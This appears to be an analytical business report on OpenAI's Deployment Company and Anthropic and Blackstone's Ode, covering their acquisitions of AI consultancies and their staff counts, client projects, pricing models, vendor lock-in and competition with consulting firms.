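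Barnaby Graff of Northslope's business operations team wrote that the company had "doubled to 120-plus people", including more than 100 forward deployed engineers. His account appears in Built In's *Northslope Company Growth, Stability & Outlook*, a page for job seekers. The page has no date, but Graff looks back on 2025 and calls Northslope a 24-month-old start-up, so he was writing in 2026. The top of the page gives 100 employees, which is probably out of date.

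Graff was advertising the company and had some reason to round up, but the number is believable. He wrote that the engineers work in teams of two or three, so 100 of them would make 33 to 50 teams, which is reasonable for a firm that had worked with more than 40 customers. The software directory Toolradar also reports that LinkedIn listed Northslope as having 51 to 200 employees in February 2026.

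Two news reports on the deal suggest very different headcounts. Axios, which broke the story, wrote that the purchase expanded the Deployment Company's bench "to hundreds" of forward deployed engineers. TNW, retelling the Axios story, wrote that Northslope "adds hundreds". Axios's figure covers the whole venture, and about 150 people from Tomoro plus 100 engineers from Northslope are enough to reach it. TNW's version would require Northslope to have at least 200 engineers, about twice as many as Graff claimed.

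Axios is almost certainly right. TNW cites no other source for the deal, so it probably misread Axios's sentence. Two later reports fit the Axios version. Zhao (赵), relaying the Wall Street Journal in late July, wrote that the Northslope purchase brought the total number of forward deployed engineers into the hundreds. In August, The State of AI, relaying The Information, wrote that the venture had spent money on firms that employ hundreds of such consultants. Tomoro and Northslope together had about 270 people.

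#### Engineers lent by OpenAI

Zhao adds that OpenAI would temporarily lend the Deployment Company some of its own forward deployed engineers to help it grow, but the article doesn't give a number or an end date. Arnaud Fournier, the venture's technology chief, had led more than 100 such engineers at OpenAI. If OpenAI lent a quarter of a team that size, the venture would gain about 25 people. That would not change the total much, but the lent engineers would know OpenAI's models and methods well and could teach the newcomers.

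OpenAI can't lend many engineers without neglecting its own customers. Colin Jarvis, who runs its in-house programme, said that projects last from a few months to several years and usually have one to five engineers. Taking one engineer off a two-person project would halve that customer's team.

The Deployment Company has presumably also hired people directly, but the number is unknown. Fournier came from OpenAI to take a permanent job, so he counts as neither absorbed nor lent.

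### Ode

Ode had about 100 engineers when it launched in July, according to TNW's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation*, and more than half had once founded a start-up. Ode grew out of Fractional AI, and Fractional's founders run it, but the figure may overstate Fractional's size because the venture had eight weeks between the purchase and the launch to hire more people.

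The July release from Hellman & Friedman and its partners also describes Anthropic engineers as part of Ode's operational core, but it is unclear whether the 100 includes them. The State of AI reports that many of Ode's people work "alongside Anthropic engineers", and Ode's job adverts mention working closely with Anthropic's teams. Both suggest that most of the Anthropic engineers stayed on Anthropic's payroll and that the 100 includes few of them.

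#### Fractional AI at the time of the sale

There is no known count of Fractional's staff on the day of the sale, and company directories disagree widely. Built In's *Fractional AI* lists 17 employees, GetLatka's *How Fractional AI CEO Chris Taylor grew Fractional AI to $4.8M revenue* lists 44 as of November 2025, and Simplify's *Fractional AI* lists 51 to 200. The Built In and Simplify figures are undated, and all three could have been right at different times, because Fractional had grown from nothing since 2024.

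GetLatka's headcount of 44 is also doubtful. It lists revenue of $4.8 million, or about $109,000 per person, which would not cover the salary of a senior engineer in San Francisco. It also states that Fractional had raised no outside money, and a company can't operate like that for long without it. Either the revenue figure is too low, the headcount is too high, or many of the 44 had only just joined. GetLatka mixes figures reported by companies with its own estimates. The $14.5 million valuation on the same page is almost exactly three times the revenue, so it may simply be a multiple of revenue and is poor evidence of what the venture paid.

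If 44 is roughly right for November, Fractional probably had between 45 and 90 people by May. It was recruiting, and in the spring it had bought the start-up Fabius, which probably added only a few people. It is unlikely to have had many more than 90, since Ode had only about 100 engineers after two more months of growth. At $1 million per person, Fractional would have cost $45 million to $90 million, less than the $100 million estimate, which assumed a staff of 100. At the same rate, Northslope, with 120 people, would have cost $120 million.

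Fabius joined Fractional about two months before the venture bought Fractional, so its people count as absorbed staff. Fractional announced the Fabius deal as an acquisition, but Ode with Anthropic's later job advert, *Bring Your Own Engineering Team*, presents Fabius as an example of how a group of friends or co-founders can join Ode together.

#### Casper Studios and the August count

Casper Studios had about a dozen consultants, some of whom may not have moved to Ode. Millward cites a statement from Chris Taylor, Ode's chief executive, that Jay Singh "and other members of the company" were joining, which could mean everyone or just two people besides Singh. Ten or more probably joined, since Ode had little reason to buy a consultancy and leave most of its consultants behind.

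On 26 August, less than a week after the Casper announcement, Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026) cited the Wall Street Journal for the claim that Ode had a "roughly 160-person senior engineering team". That is about 60 more people than in July, and Casper accounts for only about 12 of them. Ode would have had to hire about eight engineers a week for six weeks to add the other 48.

A company with $1.5 billion could do that, though it would be fast for one that promises clients only senior people. The July figure may also have been slightly old when TNW published it, or the Journal may have counted product managers or engineers from Anthropic. The State of AI reported "more than 100 people" the week before, which fits either explanation. The job board RocketList still lists Ode with 100 employees, but it dates Ode's founding to 2024, so it may have just renamed an old entry for Fractional.

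### The counts side by side

The documented minimum in the table below is the lowest count that still looks relevant, so it excludes Built In's count of 17 for Fractional. For Casper, the minimum is three, made up of Singh and two others, because "other members" is plural. The ranges are estimates.

| Group | Documented minimum | Plausible range | Source and date of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
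| Tomoro | About 150 | 140–170 | OpenAI, 11 May 2026, before closing |
| Northslope | 100 | 110–150, or none if the deal has not closed | Built In, undated, written in 2026 |
| Engineers lent by OpenAI | No number | 10–40 | Zhao, late July 2026 |
| The Deployment Company's own hires | No number | Unknown | None |
| Fractional AI | 44 | 45–90 | GetLatka, for November 2025 |
| Casper Studios | 3 | 10–13 | Millward and The State of AI, August 2026 |
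| All Ode engineers at launch | About 100 | 90–110 | TNW, July 2026 |
| All Ode engineers in late August | More than 100 | 110–160 | The State of AI and Parekh, August 2026 |

The last two rows already include people from Fractional, and the last row probably includes some from Casper, so adding these rows to the ones above would count some engineers twice.

### Did the ventures get the "hundreds" they wanted?

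The four firms had about 300 to 420 people in total. If the Northslope deal closed, that fits the "hundreds" of engineers and consultants that Reuters' sources mentioned in May. Without Northslope, the total is about 195 to 275, which only just fits that description.

OpenAI's venture, the Deployment Company, absorbed most of the staff. It gained 250 to 320 people if both of its deals closed, but only about 150 if the Northslope deal did not. Ode gained roughly 55 to 100 through its purchases. If the Journal's figure of 160 engineers is right, between a third and two thirds of Ode's team did not come from the two firms it bought, which means Ode has relied on ordinary hiring much more than the May reports of acquisition talks suggested.

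Ode's investors present its small size as an advantage. According to TNW, a Blackstone executive called its engineers "special forces" rather than a mass of forward deployed engineers. The investors may sincerely prefer a small team, but they also have an incentive to praise one because Ode has fewer engineers than its rival.

Hundreds of engineers is still few for this work. If the Deployment Company had 250 engineers and sent three to each customer, it could serve about 83 customers at once, but its partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

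### Hiring and keeping staff

Neither venture's launch announcement included a hiring target, though Ode said in July that it was hiring engineers, product leaders and operators. RocketList shows seven open roles at Ode, in places including San Francisco, Dubai and the Raleigh-Durham area of North Carolina. The number of open roles is a poor guide to how many people Ode wants, because a company can hire dozens of software engineers through one advert.

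One of the seven is the *Bring Your Own Engineering Team* advert, which invites groups of two to five engineers to apply together. Ode with Anthropic interviews them on the same day with the same panel and makes any offers at the same time. Each person can accept or decline separately. Ode then tries to put the whole group on the same first project. The advert targets people such as start-up founders changing direction and teams that have lost their jobs together.

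This is a cheap substitute for a very small acquisition, because Ode gets a team that already works well together without paying a purchase price or taking over a company's contracts and debts. Ode doesn't get the team's customers, which is one reason to buy a firm like Casper instead. Ode is still interested in buying firms. Ode with Anthropic's *Special Projects*, an advert for a generalist paid $150,000 to $240,000 a year, describes a job in which the new employee might spend one week researching possible acquisitions and the next setting up a customer database.

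Much less is known about whether the absorbed staff are staying. OpenAI did not mention bonuses or shares meant to keep Tomoro's staff when it announced that deal, and no such terms are known for the other three deals. These incentives matter a lot because other companies are eager to hire the same engineers. If 15% of Tomoro's staff left in a year, the Deployment Company would lose about 22 people, nearly twice as many as Casper employed.

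Fabius changed owners twice in a few months. Co-founder Neil Madsen said he was surprised by "how much autonomy Ode expected us to keep", and co-founder Andy Day said Ode wanted to protect the way they worked together. Ode chose both comments for a recruitment advert, so they are weak evidence of how the other staff it absorbed feel.

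## What the ventures did with the acquired teams

Ode put Fractional AI's engineers to work almost immediately and had several dozen clients by November 2026. OpenAI's venture moved more slowly, or at least publicized less of its work. In late July it was still choosing its first customers, and it may not yet have owned Tomoro or Northslope.

### A project from start to finish

The best example of how a project runs is an AI tool that one of OpenAI's own engineers helped build for the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank wanted it for analysing credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay. The acquired teams aren't known to have worked on it, so it shows the kind of work OpenAI bought them to do but not how well they do it.

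A project starts with choosing a task. OpenAI's engineers normally begin by diagnosing where AI would help most, and Anthropic expects a small team to work this out with the customer. BBVA had already chosen its task. According to Zhao (赵), the bank's risk team had been working on the tool for months before the engineer arrived. Customers that haven't done this work can lose a lot of time at this stage. American Banker's *What BBVA and Goldman Sachs get from their new bet on OpenAI* quotes Ignacio Segovia of the engineering company Altimetrik, who considers complicated old workflows a bigger obstacle in banking than the intelligence of the models. He recommends mapping a workflow from end to end before deciding which parts are ready for AI.

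The next step is to build the system. At BBVA, the engineer proposed a new design in which some AI agents review the output of others. Zhao gives no further detail, but one agent might read a borrower's accounts and draft an assessment, while a second checks each figure against the accounts. If the second agent finds a mismatch, the first has to try again. This can work well because it is often easier to spot a mistake than to avoid making it. However, agents that run on the same model may miss the same mistakes, and every extra check adds time and cost.

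Then the engineers test the system, usually on cases where the bank already knows the right answer. The new design raised the accuracy of BBVA's tool from under 60% to 80%, removing at least half of its errors.

The 80% figure is hard to judge because Zhao does not explain what counts as a correct answer. If the tool predicts which borrowers will repay, 80% could be poor, since a program that approved everyone would be right 95% of the time in a group where 95 out of 100 repay. If the tool writes long assessments and a single wrong detail makes the whole answer wrong, 80% could be very good. The figure also combines two kinds of mistake, although lending to a company that fails usually costs a bank far more than turning away a sound one. There is also no comparison with the bank's human analysts, and no evidence that BBVA now makes better loans. Some of the gain might have come anyway, from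 a newer model or a few more months of work by the bank's own team.

BBVA is also far from a typical customer. It is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, and OpenAI separately announced that all 120,000 of the bank's employees would get ChatGPT Enterprise, ten times as many as had it before. Gilles Ubaghs, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that BBVA always seems to be first with new technology, and he questioned how much its example would influence other banks.

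Somebody has to maintain the tool once it is in use. Employees still need to check its work, because one answer in five is wrong. Whenever the bank switches to a newer model, an engineer should repeat the tests, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions. Anthropic promised that its venture would support customers over the long term. OpenAI said it would design systems to improve as new models and tools appear. Neither company explained in its launch announcement who would pay for this work after the first project ends.

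Projects vary widely in size. OpenAI's in-house teams of one to five can stay for years, and Ode has used teams of three. A smaller competitor, Hyde, sends two engineers for about four weeks, according to Le Fil IA's French summary of a November report by The Information. That is eight engineer-weeks, compared with about 78 for a team of three that would stay six months. Ode's projects are probably closer to the long end. Its chief executive, Chris Taylor, said its projects are typically the most important change a client will make in the next two years, according to MarketScale's *Anthropic and Blackstone's $1.5B joint venture Ode*, which relays a TechCrunch interview.

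### First customers and results

About half of Ode's clients belong to its investors, including at least six owned by Blackstone. Le Fil IA reports that the other half have no such connection. Roughly half of the clients sell software or business services, a narrower mix than Anthropic suggested in May.

The largest revenue forecast for an Ode project comes from Chamberlain, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers. Ode's engineers are helping it build a "digital doorman" business, with cameras that recognise familiar faces and announce packages, and software that learns a household's routines. Parekh, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that Chamberlain now expects the business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030. Before the venture, its highest projection was $160 million.

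This is a forecast by a company whose owner also owns part of Ode. It is also hard to tell how much of the increase depends on Ode's work, since Chamberlain planned to put three million cameras on homes in 2026 and would presumably have earned something from them anyway. Parekh adds that AI tools made Chamberlain's advertising campaign for Amazon's Prime Day sale ten times cheaper, but doesn't make clear whether Ode was involved with them.

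Ode built an agent for LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk and compliance. The agent cuts the time needed to set up a new LogicGate customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate paid a fixed fee of a few million dollars. It also markets the agent to other companies, and planned a public launch for the end of November. Whether the fee was a good price depends on how many customers LogicGate sets up each year and how well the agent sells.

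Ode's engineers were mapping how auditors work at two accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, so that agents could take over some of the steps. Neither firm had a published result by late August. The only figure from a project involving Casper's team is still the 70% reduction in bottlenecks at Sphera, reported without a baseline.

The State of AI calls Ode's early business "a closed loop", in which the investors provide the customers, whose payments then make the venture look successful. It argues that winning a competitive bid against Accenture would be better evidence of quality. The objection has weakened since August, because Le Fil IA's figures show that Ode also finds clients elsewhere. But those figures count clients, not revenue, so Ode could still earn most of its money from its owners' companies. It is also unknown whether the outside clients considered any other supplier.

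The Deployment Company has shown much less. Zhao reported in late July that it would give priority to companies with a long relationship with OpenAI. Those customers are easier to win, and their staff already know the models. But OpenAI could most easily have served these same customers without a new company, so early success with them would be weak evidence of how the venture will do with its partners' portfolio companies. It is unclear what the company has done since July. Tomoro's work for Virgin Atlantic and Supercell predates the purchase, so it isn't a result of the venture.

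### How Ode charges for its work

Most of Ode's clients pay a fixed fee to have a custom tool built and launched. Fewer than 10% pay a bonus that depends on results, although Ode wants that share to grow.

A bonus moves some of the risk from the customer to the supplier. Suppose a project costs the supplier $2 million and has an even chance of success. The customer gains $8 million if it works and nothing if it fails. The table shows each side's profit or loss under three possible contracts. The numbers are invented.

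| Contract | Customer, if it works | Customer, if it fails | Supplier, if it works | Supplier, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of $3 million | +$5 million | −$3 million | +$1 million | +$1 million |
| $1.8 million, plus $2.4 million on success | +$3.8 million | −$1.8 million | +$2.2 million | −$0.2 million |
| Nothing up front, $6 million on success | +$2 million | $0 | +$4 million | −$2 million |

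On average, each side makes $1 million under all three contracts, but the contracts differ in who loses money when the project fails. Under the fixed fee, the customer loses $3 million and the supplier makes its usual profit. If the supplier is paid only on success, it loses everything it spent and the customer loses nothing.

The supplier must also judge its chances well. If only 30% of such projects succeed, it still earns $1 million per project under the fixed fee, but its average profit falls to $520,000 under the mixed contract, and under the third it loses $200,000 on average. A company with $1.5 billion behind it can survive a run of failures that would ruin a firm of Casper's size, which is one advantage of selling to a venture like Ode.

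The harder problem is agreeing on what success means. Ode's bonuses generally depend on the EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of one part of the client's business. Suppose a division earns $20 million and the target is $22 million. If it raises its prices and earns an extra $2.5 million, Ode gets its bonus even if the new tool is useless. If the division loses a big customer, Ode may get nothing even if its work was excellent. Many companies can't measure the effect of AI at all. In a survey by the research firm IDC, cited by American Banker, only half of organisations could point to any measurable value from their AI investments.

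Ode deals with this by setting the bonus terms after the client has signed. It first collects data in an exploratory phase, then negotiates the baseline and targets. This should produce more sensible targets, but a client that has already signed has less bargaining power.

Some Ode executives had wanted to invest in clients, but Blackstone's teams rejected the idea and preferred bonuses. Every Blackstone company among Ode's clients still pays a fixed fee. Hyde has gone further and tied nearly half of its contract revenue to results such as car sales. The Deployment Company could do the same, because Northslope based its contracts on results before OpenAI agreed to buy it.

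### Dependence on a single supplier

A client of either venture may come to rely on one AI developer for its model, the workflows around it, and advice about what to build next. Parekh believes the developers want this kind of "long tie-in".

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has warned other chief executives that AI developers are collecting their data and know-how and will eventually compete with them. Karp has an interest in giving this warning, because Palantir offers itself as protection against the threat. Axios has no such interest, but it also lists intellectual property, security and the cost of AI among the worries that could hold customers back.

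In August, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, which it considered essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. OpenAI was previewing a system that would look for misuse without keeping customers' data. For the ventures' clients, though, what the engineers learn may matter more than what data the developers store. An engineer who spends months inside a company learns a great deal about how it works, and both ventures plan to reuse what their engineers learn with other clients. Contracts can protect documents and code much more easily than they can stop engineers from carrying ideas to the next client.

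Ode's clients own the software it builds for them. They can keep using it or resell it, as LogicGate does, without paying royalties. Owning the software makes them more independent than customers of Anthropic's own engineering team, which prefers to keep ownership of what it writes and license it to customers. Some companies have refused that condition.

A client that owns the code can replace Claude with another developer's model, but the switch takes work. The client can keep the connections to its own databases, but it has to rewrite some of the instructions and repeat all the tests. If it relies on skills and connectors that Casper's team sets up inside Anthropic's products, it may have to move those too.

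Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm* that Ode addresses the worry about models with a "Claude-first" approach that still allows rivals' models. Eddie Siegel, Ode's technology chief, told TechCrunch that choosing a model matters but is a small part of the work compared with engineering the system around it.

Siegel is probably right about how the hours are spent, and Fractional AI's former partnership with OpenAI suggests that his team can work with other models. But a policy of using rivals' models only where Claude does not fit still favours Anthropic in close cases. If a rival's model did the same job but cost 30% less, Claude would still fit, and Ode would have no obvious reason to mention the alternative. No figures are available on how often Ode has chosen another developer's model.

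The Deployment Company's position on using rival models is less clear. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote only about connecting its own models to customers' systems, and neither ruled out rival models nor promised to consider them. Constellation Research predicted that the venture would never use Anthropic's models, which fits the announcement, but the announcement doesn't confirm it. Customers who care about this may want it settled in their contracts.

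### Consultancies as partners and competitors

Bain & Company, Capgemini and McKinsey each own part of the Deployment Company and also compete with it. Anthropic said its new venture would join the same partner network as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, though *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the venture as a direct competitor to the big consulting firms. The ventures and consultancies are competing for a large market, since companies spend about six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software.

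Anthropic's solution is to leave the largest customers to the consultancies and give mid-sized ones to Ode. Anthropic's in-house engineers are to concentrate on projects that matter to the company's strategy or mission. The division seems workable, but it could break down with customers such as Baker Tilly and Citrin Cooperman. Both are professional services firms, and if Ode's agents make their auditors more productive, they may want to sell similar help to their own clients.

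OpenAI has not drawn such a line. Alongside the Deployment Company, it put $150 million into a partner network that includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. That is less than 4% of the $4 billion raised for its own venture, but the partners have far more people than the venture does. IBM joined the network in August and plans to certify thousands of consultants and engineers, according to *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026).

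The consultancies bring experience as well as staff. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at Gartner, argued that AI developers have the technical skills but lack the access to boards and top executives needed to discuss how a whole business should change. OpenAI replied that it regularly talks to boards about AI strategy. Both can be right, because discussing AI with a board is very different from persuading 5,000 employees to change how they work. Consultancies have much more experience with the second task, which neither Tomoro nor Fractional AI was built to do.

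Hiring a consultancy doesn't guarantee neutral advice either. Mark Tauschek of Info-Tech Research Group told Greiner that capable consulting firms are all "picking their horses" among the AI developers, and that customers will choose a consultancy that works with their preferred supplier. But Accenture works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer that wants to compare models would do better with a firm like that, provided the assigned consultants know both developers' products.

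### Did the purchases meet demand?

In May, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, described the shortage of engineers who can put advanced AI to work as one of the main bottlenecks for businesses. In the week of 19 October, he said that Ode, even after both of its purchases, could not keep up with demand from clients, which was growing almost parabolically. *Anthropic进军欧洲咨询业，加速抢食传统IT咨询市场* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives this remark in Chinese translation.

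Gray's firm owns part of Ode and benefits if it appears to have a long queue of customers. But several people involved in the venture also told TechCrunch in July that demand for such engineers already exceeded supply, and The Information's report in November again described the shortage as the main limit on growth.

The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Ode had 160 engineers. If it put three on each project, it could run about 53 projects at once. It had several dozen clients, some of which may have had more than one project, so it was probably close to capacity. Casper's dozen or so consultants would have been enough for four more teams.

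Purchases like these were unlikely to end the shortage, because they move engineers between employers without adding to the total. Fractional AI's engineers were already building AI systems, partly for Blackstone's own companies. They can now work on the projects Ode considers most important, but other projects still have to wait.

Training also adds people, though less experienced ones than the acquisitions did. In October, Anthropic announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 deployment engineers at its customers and partners by the end of 2027. That is $10,000 per person, about 1% of the middle price per person assumed earlier for the four acquisitions. The programme won't give a typical programmer the experience of a former founder who has worked for ten years, but many companies may only need someone who can connect Claude to their records and keep it working.

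Anthropic is also planning a second services company, this time in Europe. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic will back the company together with Hg, a London private equity firm. Anthropic and Hg declined to comment. The consultancy will be a new, independent company, so it is neither an acquisition by Ode nor a branch of it.

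Anthropic's venture with Hg is to have offices in London and Berlin and to send engineers and consultants mainly to companies that sell software to other businesses, including some that Hg owns. Anthropic will invest its own money, and Hg will invest through the funds it manages. Anthropic has worked with Hg's companies since 2024. OpenAI, by contrast, moved into Britain by buying Tomoro.

The European company had not launched when the Financial Times reported on it in October. It was aiming to launch at the end of 2026, and there is no confirmation that it has done so. It will need the same kind of engineers that Ode can't find enough of. Hg already has about 150 AI specialists, but they are expected to stay in their current team and work alongside the new company. The company will therefore have to hire its own staff, borrow some from Anthropic or buy a services firm.
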